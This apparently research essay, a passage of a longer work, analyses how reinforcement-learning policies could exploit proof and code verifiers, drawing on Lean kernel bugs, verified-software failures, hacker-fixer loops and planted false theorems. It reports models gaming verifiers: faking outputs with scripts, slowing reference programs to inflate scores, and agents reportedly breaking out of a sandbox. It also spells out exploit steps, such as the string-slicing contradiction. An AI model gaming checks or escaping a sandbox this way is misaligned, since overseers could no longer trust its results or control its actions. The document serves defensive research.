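Deliberate search also needs fewer successes than reinforcement learning. One proof of False was enough for Selsam to file a report. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit earned at least 234 rewards before it became common. The number may be quite different for Lean proofs, but a single reward is unlikely to make an exploit common.

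How often training would produce a kernel exploit depends on how often the policy attacks the kernel and how often those attacks succeed. Ren and colleagues sampled 8,192 proofs in each iteration. Suppose a policy attacks the kernel in one proof out of 10,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. It would then produce a working exploit about once every 122 iterations, and 234 of them would take some 28,500 iterations if the rate stayed constant. If a better model succeeded half the time, it would produce an exploit every two or three iterations, and 234 would take about 570. These rates are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of either one for a kernel. The 2026 discoveries show that models are getting better at breaking kernels when they try, but they don't show how often a model would try.

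That first rate may not stay low, because a policy that has learned to exploit easier checkers, like the model in Anthropic's experiment, could try the same with Lean, even if training on Lean alone would not have led it to examine the kernel.

Kumar's and Hulin's exploits both needed a metaprogram, which a model can write in an ordinary Lean file. A verifier that accepts only ordinary proof steps blocks both exploits without fixing either bug. Similarly, a verifier that limits each check to 8 gigabytes of memory is safe from the overflowing counter.

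Rocq's termination bug attracted less attention than the Collatz proof, but it is more worrying for training because it required only recursive functions of an unusual but legal form, without a metaprogram, plugin or colliding hashes. A model that writes many such functions might accidentally produce one that the kernel wrongly accepts. Most exploits in EleutherAI's fine-tuning study began with accidents of this kind. The model would be rewarded only if the function also helped prove the theorem at hand.

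OpenAI may be an exception. Max writes that it is unclear whether the company found all the bugs it reported to Lean's developers by looking for them, or whether some surfaced when a model cheated during training. The release notes favour the first explanation, since they describe the September bugs as the product of adversarial testing. The agent's second exploit also favours it, because a second exploit is useful for understanding a fault but not for collecting rewards. The inputs don't show which explanation is right. All three had to be built deliberately, but a policy that had learned to attack its verifier would also do that. If any of those bugs came out of a training run, it would be the first known case of reinforcement learning finding a hole in a proof kernel.

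## Where formally verified software still failed

The kernel holes of 2026 took deliberate work to exploit, but there may be easier ones in the rest of the trusted computing base, such as in the theorem statement or the programs that call the kernel. Software engineers have long worked with proved cores surrounded by unproved parts. In *formal verification*, they write a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification, and other people then test or attack the verified program.

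### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can make a correct program give wrong results without warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a fuzzer that generates random C programs, and reported the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared a checksum of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of code whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined.

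The researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, most of which has been proved to preserve a program's meaning. Six of CompCert's bugs silently produced wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One of them turned a signed comparison into an unsigned one, so −1 ≤ 1 evaluated to false.

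Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. It set no limit on a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large to fit. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected them, so the gap did no harm.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues fuzzed CompCert for about six CPU-years, and by early 2011 they could find no wrong-code bug in the version under development. A compiler's middle stage rearranges code to make it faster, and they had found bugs in that stage in every compiler they tested except CompCert.

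This is good evidence for formal proof, because the same fuzzer found hundreds of bugs elsewhere, but it doesn't show that no bugs were left. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that Csmith had also apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM when other techniques found many more. A fuzzer stops finding bugs when it has exhausted the kinds of program it can generate, and Csmith generated none with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers. Ordinary bug-fixing can also produce good results on one fuzzer's inputs. In a test with a million random programs, LLVM 2.4 mistranslated 7.5% of them, and LLVM 2.8 mistranslated only about two programs. A proof also covers programs that no fuzzer generates.

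### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The proofs covered the notoriously error-prone protocols that the servers use to coordinate. In more than eight months of reading and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. By comparison, the issue trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs from a single year.

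The 16 bugs were in the parts that connect the proved code to everything else, typically only a few hundred lines:

| Location | Bugs | Bugs that could let a wrong program pass verification |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | 0 |
| Specification | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. That is serious for users, but the four bugs in the last column are closer to soundness holes in a reward verifier.

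The worst of the four bugs was in NuBuild, the program that built IronFleet. NuBuild ran the verifier and searched its output for a line giving the number of errors. If the underlying prover crashed, that line could still report no errors, and NuBuild did not read the second message, which mentioned the crash. IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash, so NuBuild passed every program, including one that asserted *false*. DeepSeek's checking program later made much the same mistake when it counted a proof as correct because Lean had reported no errors.

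One of the specification bugs concerned repeated messages. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include this guarantee.

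The researchers also wrote a tool that disables code at random and reruns the verifier. On three functions they chose, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to remove the feature and still pass, all well below the 76,800 rollouts in the hundred-step run described earlier. But if a single attempt had to get all three edits right independently, the average would be about 54 million.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A bug in verified code survives only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, and honest developers rarely make both.

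Reinforcement learning weakens this protection. The policy writes thousands of different programs and is rewarded for any that pass, including those whose faults match a gap in the specification. Programs with such faults can also be easier to write than correct ones. For example, a server needs extra code to ignore duplicate requests instead of carrying them out again, so a policy could find this exploit by leaving that code out.

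Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the verifier's core, but they had not set out to look for them, so this is little evidence that none exist. A later case shows that such faults do exist. Many verifiers use a program called a *solver* to check whether any input makes the software go wrong, and accept the software as correct if the solver reports that there is none. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the solver cvc5 reported that 2a + b = 4 has no solution, although a = 2 and b = 0 is one. The solver had treated a and b as the digits of a two-digit binary number, which cannot exceed 3, without checking that each was 0 or 1. The bug could have let a flawed program pass as verified. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier on a collection of programs, not while attacking cvc5, and wrote the fix that became part of cvc5 in February 2026.

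### Compression and cryptography in 2026

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved its main functions correct. One theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip with AFL++ and tools that detect memory errors. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

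The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and 105.8 million executions and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. If the executions were independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such errors below 1 in 35 million for the kinds of input these fuzzers produced.

The agent found two failures, both involving a 156-byte ZIP file that gave a false size for its contents. When the stated size was several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. Nobody had proved theorems about the code that reads archives, or specified that it should compare the stated size with the real one. When the stated size was the largest 64-bit number, the fault was in the Lean runtime. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records and the sum wrapped around to 23, so it reserved only 23 bytes for data that could be much longer. Lean (2026) lists a fix in version 4.29.1.

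The clean result is due at least as much to Lean as to the proofs. Ordinary Lean code cannot write past the end of an array, even if no one has proved anything about the code. The fuzzing also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it was a weak test of whether the output was correct.

The theorem about compression also shows how a correct proof can establish too little. It would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. The agents proved more about lean-zip, including facts about the compressed format. But if a training task rewarded any program that satisfied this one theorem, the policy could earn full reward without compressing anything.

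In libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, it was harder to tell which parts the proofs covered. Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, reported several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and recalled that in late 2025 libcrux had silently given wrong outputs on some platforms. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied that the platform bug was in an unverified fallback routine and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

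He also described the nine-year record of HACL*, an older library that he helped to develop. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. More commonly, users found bugs in the connecting code, even though it was less than 1% of the total.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports two errors in libcrux's specification and one in a proof. The first error is in a step that expands a small number y of d bits into a larger one. Under the cryptographic standard, the program multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, it should add half the divisor before dividing, which is 8 when d = 4. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for a different step, so for y = 0 it gave 1,664 / 16 = 104 instead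 of 0.

The program itself added the right constant, so a proof that it matched this specification should have failed, but the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant module without checking it. The same kind of setting hid the error in the proof, a claim that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found that the build skipped slow modules by default and that no automated process in the repository enabled the full check. Symbolic Software sells security audits and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and the build settings are better evidence than Bhargavan's general description of company practice.

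Bhargavan's statement is still true in a narrow sense, because these three errors did not make the program give wrong answers. But nobody had completed the proofs for those modules, so their correct answers were due to careful programming and testing.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects managed them very differently. He recommends clear documentation and automated proof checks. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the tool that translates libcrux's code into the language of the proofs. If the translation behaves differently from the running program, a proof about the translation guarantees nothing about the program.

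### The Linux eBPF verifier

The eBPF verifier in Linux resembles a reward verifier more closely than CompCert does, because it accepts or rejects programs written by people who may benefit from a wrong acceptance, whereas nobody gains directly when CompCert mistranslates a program. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The verifier, about 20,000 lines of code, examines each program first and should reject any that could read or change memory it isn't allowed to access. An attacker who gets a harmful program past it may gain full control of the machine. Linux no longer lets ordinary users load eBPF programs, but according to a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, attackers can still break into a process or container that has permission to load them.

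The verifier cannot try every input, so it tracks the values each variable might take. If its estimate is too broad, the verifier rejects some safe programs. The estimate must never leave out a value that can occur, because the safety checks rely on it.

Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a bug that let the verifier accept an unsafe program. When a program stored −1 in a 64-bit slot, which is 64 ones in binary, the verifier first converted the number to 32 bits and recorded 32 zeros followed by 32 ones. An attacker could shift the stored number 32 places to the right and keep only the last bit, which the verifier calculated as 0 although it was really 1. After more arithmetic, the verifier calculated that the program would copy 8 bytes when it would copy 16. The extra bytes overwrote a memory address that the program then used, which gave the attacker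 access to the rest of the kernel's memory. Sun and Su fixed the bug by deleting one type conversion.

Fuzzers have trouble finding such bugs because a wrong acceptance is usually silent, as *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) points out. To solve this, Sun and Su ran an accepted program and recorded a value that one of its variables took. They then added a forbidden operation that would run only if the variable had that value. A sound verifier has to reject the new program because the variable can have that value, so an acceptance reveals a bug.

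In one month, Sun and Su found 15 bugs in code that had been through extensive testing and security review. Two could give an attacker full control, and one of those two had been there for four years. Some of the 15 were in the part that estimates numerical ranges, which other researchers had formally verified. Sun and Su explain that such proofs can rest on an incomplete specification or on a description that no longer matches the code.

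Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* that proofs have not gone beyond the range estimates because the verifier is large and changes quickly. Its developers also lack a complete written specification of which programs are safe, so they add rules piecemeal with each new feature. The researchers wrote their own specification and fuzzed the verifier to find programs on which the two disagreed. They found at least 13 more bugs, some of which made the verifier reject safe programs. Another bug, in a shortcut that skips parts of a program resembling parts already checked, made the verifier accept a program that could leak most of a secret memory address. The fault in the Lean kernel's cache also came from code written to save time.

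The eBPF record is evidence that a checker can still have holes after years of expert attention. It is weaker evidence that a policy would find them by accident. Storing −1 is ordinary, and Sun and Su's original test program did it harmlessly, but the exploit needed several more steps chosen to turn the verifier's mistake into a dangerous copy.

### A contradiction from string slicing

The "Fermat" bug of September 2026 shows how a proof assistant can accept a false theorem without any fault in its kernel. The bug was in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. Like many Lean functions, it has both a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code that runs fast. Users of `native_decide` trust the two to agree.

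Trail of Bits, a security company, found an input on which they did not agree, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review tool. The exploit takes four steps:

1. Ask for one byte of a non-empty string, starting at an astronomically large position.
2. Use Lean's ordinary evaluation to prove that the result is empty, as the logical definition requires.
3. Use `native_decide` to prove that the result is the whole original string, because that is what the compiled code returns.
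4. Conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from this contradiction prove Fermat's Last Theorem or anything else.

`native_decide` adds the result of the compiled code as an axiom, and the kernel correctly derives the contradiction from that axiom. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later. Skrivan and Morrison (2023) had discussed an earlier contradiction through compiled code on the Lean forum, in an example that involved random bytes.

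Whether a training run was vulnerable to this exploit depended on how the developers had set up the verifier. The false-acceptance rate was zero if the verifier rejected proofs with unexpected axioms, but close to one if it allowed `native_decide`, as Kimina-Prover's apparently did. In that case, the same few lines would have worked on every theorem.

The policy would still have had to write those lines, and it would rarely need to slice a string at an enormous position in a proof in algebra or number theory. The overflow behind lean-zip's problem also required a number near the largest that 64 bits can hold. AFL is more likely than a mathematics model to produce such numbers, or broken files.

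### The same gaps in a training pipeline

A pipeline that trains models on proofs or programs has the same kinds of unproved parts as these systems: a parser that extracts the answer, a sandbox that runs the code, a script that reads the checker's verdict, and a theorem or tests that somebody wrote. The cases above support Rute's view that careful checking makes holes in a proved core rare, but they give much less reason to expect a whole pipeline to be free of them.

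The parts differ greatly in how often an ordinary attempt would trigger a flaw. The kernel exploits in Lean needed metaprograms, colliding hashes or other unusual constructions, but a crash was enough to make NuBuild pass everything, and HACL*'s users found bugs just by running the library on an untested platform. Suppose a policy triggers a kernel flaw once in a billion attempts and a parser flaw once in 10,000. Over a run of 76,800 rollouts, it would be expected to trigger the parser flaw about eight times and the kernel flaw 0.00008 times. Making the kernel perfect, for instance by using a checker with its own correctness proof, would hardly change the expected total.

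A mistake in the script that reads verdicts can be easy to detect. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that included deliberately wrong programs, and any verifier that accepted one was broken. The tests as a whole detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. A training team can do the same by submitting false theorems and wrong answers through the same route as the policy's outputs. GasStationManager's planted false theorems serve this purpose during training.

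Wrong specifications are harder to catch this way because the checker is working correctly. If a theorem omits a condition that its author intended, a proof of the theorem as written is valid in every kernel. The defects that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in Lean benchmarks and the errors in HACL* and libcrux show that specialists make such mistakes. A test helps only if someone thinks of an output that meets the written specification but not the intended one.

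A policy that exploits a misstated theorem usually earns reward only on that one task, whereas the NuBuild bug would have worked on every program. But a policy trained on thousands of incomplete specifications could still learn a general habit of doing only what each one requires, because doing so can repeatedly earn reward.

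## Whether patching and multiple checkers keep ahead

Developers usually repair a hole quickly once they know about it. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug in an hour, although it had gone unnoticed since the first version of Lean 4. Premise 4 therefore depends mostly on how soon somebody finds the hole.

Delay in repairing the verifier is harmful because the repair does not change what the policy has already learned. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, exploits persisted even after the developers had fixed the verifier's flaws and restored an earlier copy of the model.

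### Fixed effort against growing search

In his August 2026 essay, Millidge expects patching to fall behind the search for exploits. He describes current practice as fixing flaws by hand as they appear. People can only do so much of this, while the search grows exponentially stronger every year and longer tasks give models more actions to try. He argues that a verifier that withstands weak search will eventually fail if the search keeps getting stronger.

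Millidge doubts that automating the defence would change the outcome. Developers could train a reward model against the policy so that both improve together, but he thinks this will probably work for a while and then fail. The policy can make unlimited attempts and get a score for each, whereas the reward model has to learn what counts as cheating, and in unclear cases only people can supply that judgement.

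However, if Böhme and Falk's law for fuzzers applies, a search that grows tenfold every year finds roughly the same number of new holes each year, so a team of fixed size could keep up. But the law assumes that the searcher itself doesn't change, and Lean's run of soundness bugs in the summer of 2026 shows how suddenly the rate can rise.

The lack of human labels also matters less for proofs than for most tasks. A proof of False is wrong whatever anyone intended, so a defender can recognise a kernel exploit without asking a person to judge it. Changes to a program are harder to judge this way because nobody can write down everything that makes one acceptable.

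The optimistic case is that a small checker has a finite number of holes, so permanent repairs would eventually close them all. Defenders can also read the source code and start looking for holes before training begins. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an earlier warning about proof assistants, attributed Lean's weaknesses to a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. The commenter also said that the kernel had no known holes, which was true until July 2026.

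Finding and fixing a finite number of bugs can still take decades. According to the same post, Agda, another proof assistant, had 74 closed and nine open reports of proofs of False. New code can also add bugs, such as the termination bug that Rocq's developers introduced in version 8.20. The argument works best for a checker that is small and rarely changes.

Millidge thinks developers could do much more than they do now. By his account, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked outside services in 2026 after the company gave them tasks with missing files. He would let an agent report such a task as impossible, with evidence that a program can check. He would also have the verifier keep an archive of past exploits, which the policy does not have.

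### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Ray proposes attacking the verifier before any model trains on it. He wrote faulty verifiers for mathematics answers, for tool calls (the structured commands with which a model operates other software) and for short programs. He then generated wrong answers of known kinds and gave each one to the faulty verifier and to a stricter version. Any answer that only the faulty verifier accepted pointed to something to repair. These are the averages over ten rounds:

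| Task | Wrong answers per round | Accepted by the faulty verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from a few simple rules. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. The code verifier had accepted programs that just printed the expected result. Ignoring printed text cut its errors from 55 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest. Tool calls needed five additional checks, each of which removed some of the errors.

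Defenders also get better feedback than the one-bit reward a policy receives. Ray kept the answers on which the two verifiers disagreed and altered them further. After one round, every new test case passed the faulty verifier and failed the strict one.

This is good evidence that developers can find and close common holes with little effort, but it provides little evidence about rare ones, because Ray planted the bugs himself and tested the strict verifiers on the same kinds of answer that had exposed them. Even if the 1,200 wrong mathematics answers had been independent samples, the 3/n rule would show only that the remaining false-acceptance rate was below 1 in 400. At that rate, 76,800 wrong answers of these kinds would include about 192 exploits. Detecting a one-in-a-million hole with 95% confidence takes about three million tests.

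More tests of the same kinds may not help either. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a Lean checker written in Lean, observes that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered an error possible. A developer who overlooks a case in the checker can easily overlook it again in the tests.

A low false-acceptance rate can also be meaningless if the verifier cannot parse the answers. Ray gave 80 invalid tool calls to jsonschema, an existing validator, which accepted none of them. But it had been unable to parse any of the 80, so the result did not show whether it could recognise a bad call. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many answers a verifier can parse alongside how many wrong ones it accepts.

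### Models that attack and repair

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used language models to search for verifier flaws that nobody had planted. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not read the verifiers, yet they found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

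The researchers then automated the repairs with a loop of three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the verifier to reject the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the edited verifier rejects its solution, the loop undoes the edit.

Gemini 3 Flash acted as both the hacker, which could read the verifier's code, and the fixers, which could share repairs across tasks. The researchers then attacked the repaired verifiers with stronger models that could not see the code. KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench contains varied command-line tasks.

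| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

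KernelBench was the easier case because the 100 tasks used share one verifier. The first task's final verifier consisted of repairs that fixers had made while working on 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench tests a different result in every task, so a repair often helps with only one task. Some of its holes cannot be closed in the verifier. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container this looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

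Access to the code gave the defenders an advantage. One KernelBench score divided the running time of a reference program by that of the submission. In two cases, hackers that could read the verifier's code raised this score by slowing the reference program down, and one reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attackers without the code found this exploit.

A hacker's failure to find more exploits is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. When Zhong and colleagues ran the loop without code access or shared repairs, the hacker stopped after two rounds and the loop marked the task as robust. But 52% of the attacks based on published exploits still worked, and Opus 4.7 without hints succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

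The KernelBench loop also produced a final verifier that rejected every honest solution from both test models. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of a solver model. That solution did not use a standard method for submitting programs, so no one noticed when the fixers blocked it. One extra repair brought acceptance back to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus without letting any attack through.

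The same correction had a worse result on the earlier verifier from round 5. Gemini's unhinted attacks succeeded 61% of the time, up from 2% in round 2, because the round 5 verifier had been stopping many exploits only through rules that also stopped honest work. A repair doesn't last if developers have to remove it because it blocks honest work.

Unlike these tests, training does not instruct the policy to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that their repairs worked much better against exploits devised by models than against those devised by people, and a policy's exploits should resemble the models'. They also expect a hacker to think of most of what a policy from the same generation would try. Neither argument applies to accidental exploits, which attackers might never try on purpose.

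### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker helps only with the flawed outputs that it rejects after the other has accepted them. If A and B are the events that each accepts a flawed proof, the probability that both do is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

This equals P(A) × P(B) only if the checkers fail independently. Suppose each accepts one in 1,000 flawed proofs of some kind, and a policy writes 76,800 such proofs:

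| Chance that B accepts what A accepted | Chance that both accept | Expected number accepted by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 1 in a million | 0.08 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 15 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 1 in 1,000 | 77 |

With independent failures, the second checker removes practically every exploit. If it shares a fifth of the other's failures, 15 remain.

Two checkers can accept the same flawed proof even if their teams share no code, because some proofs are harder to check than others. Suppose both checkers always reject 99% of flawed proofs, and each accepts 10% of the other 1%, which are harder to check, independently of the other checker. Each then accepts one in 1,000 flawed proofs overall, and both accept one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent across all flawed proofs. Lean's rules for new data types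 are a likely source of these harder cases.

Results from the Lean Kernel Arena show that proof checkers accepted the same invalid proofs more often than chance predicts. In late November 2026, the Arena ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. If these had fallen at random across the proofs, pairs of checkers would have made the same mistake about four times, but they did so 29 times. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Some checkers are versions of the same program, but leaving out the two most obvious pairs still gives 23 shared mistakes, where chance predicts about three. The proofs were chosen to be difficult, so the results don't show how often such mistakes occur on ordinary outputs. They do show that multiplying the checkers' error rates would badly underestimate the chance of a shared mistake.

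Learned reward models have the same problem. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on coding tasks that it could game, for instance by hard-coding outputs. With one reward model, it gamed 56.9% of the tasks. Averaging several independently trained reward models lowered this only to 40.6%. The researchers reduced it to 18.4% with an *auditor*, a classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input. They had trained the auditor against a model rewarded for cheating undetected. They attribute the weakness of a related method, which looks for disagreement between reward models, to biases the models share from their training data.

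The way developers combine the verdicts also affects how easily the policy can learn to fool both checkers. If both have to accept an output, an exploit gets no reward unless it fools both in the same rollout. If the reward is the average of the two verdicts, fooling only one still gets half the reward, so training can reinforce that exploit before the policy finds a way to fool the other.

Requiring all checkers to agree increases false rejections. If ten checkers each wrongly reject 2% of valid proofs, independently of one another, together they reject 18%. As the drift-penalty calculation showed, false rejections can make an exploit more common by lowering the reward for honest work. Developers can reduce this problem by using additional checkers to raise an alarm without changing the reward.

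### Comparator and the independent kernels

In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed two Lean checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify. Both tools loaded Lean's compiled files directly into memory, where a malformed number could make the kernel's checks give wrong results. SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours.

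The exploit failed against Comparator, which treats the submitted files as hostile. A user writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator then takes these steps with the submitted solution:

1. It builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted file.
3. It checks the proof's axioms against a permitted list.
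4. It passes the exported proof to Lean's kernel.

In Hanson's case, the export turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer worked.

Users can also have nanoda check the proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains that the guarantee then requires only one of the two kernels to be correct. The Collatz proof did not meet this condition, because the version of nanoda that wrongly accepted it was out of date. The guarantee also requires a working sandbox and a trustworthy statement of the theorem.

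Some tasks leave part of the statement for the model to fill in. For example, a task could ask a model to fill a blank with "true" or "false" and then prove that the blank is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The model can instead put the hypothesis itself in the blank, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so according to Reservoir, a person or another program must always check such answers. A policy would need very little search to find this exploit, even with a sound kernel.

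The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different precautions for honest proof attempts and for possibly malicious ones. A policy in training fits neither description well, because it may not intend to mislead, but training rewards any proof that passes. The precautions against malicious proofs are therefore the safer choice.

Joachim Breitner counted five checkers in the Arena in February 2026, and by November it had 36 entries. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the November results. Repairs also last longer because developers can run every past exploit in the Arena's collection against each new version, though the collection cannot test for holes that nobody has found.

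Lean4lean also rejected all 97, though it wrongly rejected seven of 150 valid proofs. It adds less protection than a separately designed checker would. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. De Moura's postmortem confirms that it shared the bug behind the Collatz proof.

The lean4lean project also aims to prove that the checker is correct, but the proof is unfinished. According to Thomas, one of the last gaps is in nested data types, where the Collatz bug was. A completed proof would rule out mistakes of that kind if it describes Lean's logic correctly. Lean itself would check the proof, but a proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend by accident on a bug in the kernel.

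Candle is further along, with a machine-checked proof of soundness that reaches down to the machine code it runs. But it implements the logic of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, and that logic is simpler than Lean's. Somebody has to translate a Lean proof before Candle can check it, and the translation needs checking too. Breitner is working on part of this problem with a tool that rewrites Lean's data types in simpler terms.

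### Planted false theorems

GasStationManager proposed a test that needs no second checker. Developers add theorems they know to be false to the training problems, and if the verifier accepts a proof of one, it has a flaw. They can also add a theorem and its negation, even if nobody knows which is true, because a verifier that accepts proofs of both must have a flaw.

A small number of planted theorems can be enough to detect an exploit. Suppose 1% of the problems are planted and the policy uses the exploit equally often on all problems. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the lowest number of rewards from an exploit on ordinary problems before any onset was 234. By that point, the policy would have used the exploit on about 2.4 planted problems on average, giving a 91% chance of at least one alarm. With 5% planted, an alarm is practically certain.

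Planting false theorems in the training set catches only exploits that a policy would use on a false theorem. It misses a proof that takes advantage of one misstated problem. Rute added that a language model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement but might try one that is less clearly false. The planted theorems therefore need to look like the rest of the training set.

GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model the planted theorems catch, the models they keep may have "evolved" to avoid the traps. He did not know whether this was realistic.

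Suppose a developer trains 100 models. Seventy do not cheat, 24 cheat on any theorem, and six cheat only on theorems that look true. Testing with planted theorems exposes the 24, and discarding them lowers the share of cheating models from 30% to about 8%. But the planted theorems can't detect the remaining six, so the developer could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

Selecting among a few finished models applies fairly little optimization pressure. The danger is greater if the alarms affect the reward, because thousands of updates can teach the policy to tell planted theorems from ordinary ones. Millidge describes the same risk for tasks that developers deliberately make impossible, and would keep auditing ordinary tasks at random. A safer response to an alarm is to stop the run, fix the flaw and resume from a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared. Developers can also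 reserve some planted theorems only for testing the trained model.

GasStationManager also proposed having a language model read each proof without access to Lean. He tried this on one of the DeepSeek proofs that had exploited the front end, and OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both detected that `apply?` had left a step unproved. But they also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its chain of commands. Their mistakes were very different from Lean's, as a second checker's should be, but these early versions made too many mistakes to be used to decide the reward. Newer models may do better.

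### Forty-eight hours

Max and Thomas bet on how quickly people would notice a flawed AI-written proof that has passed Comparator. Max wins if at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss such a proof and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem's statement. They announced the bet in the second half of 2026, so it may stay open until late 2027.

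Both men expect more exploits. Max thinks some will get past the experts because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and those models are becoming more capable. His work in computer security has also taught him not to trust apparent guarantees. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Inspecting the software would not reveal this weakness.

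Thomas relies on experts having many ways to examine a proof. Comparator's exported file contains no code that could run, so experts can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect every part. An exploit has to look normal in every inspection. The Collatz proof, for example, would have failed at Lean's front end. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, because a model can produce 100 million lines. He also admits that he gave little thought to errors in the theorem's statement.

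The Collatz episode does not settle which of them is right. Three days passed between publication and the bug report, which is longer than the bet requires. But Max concedes that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. A disproof of a famous conjecture also attracts suspicion that a routine lemma would not.

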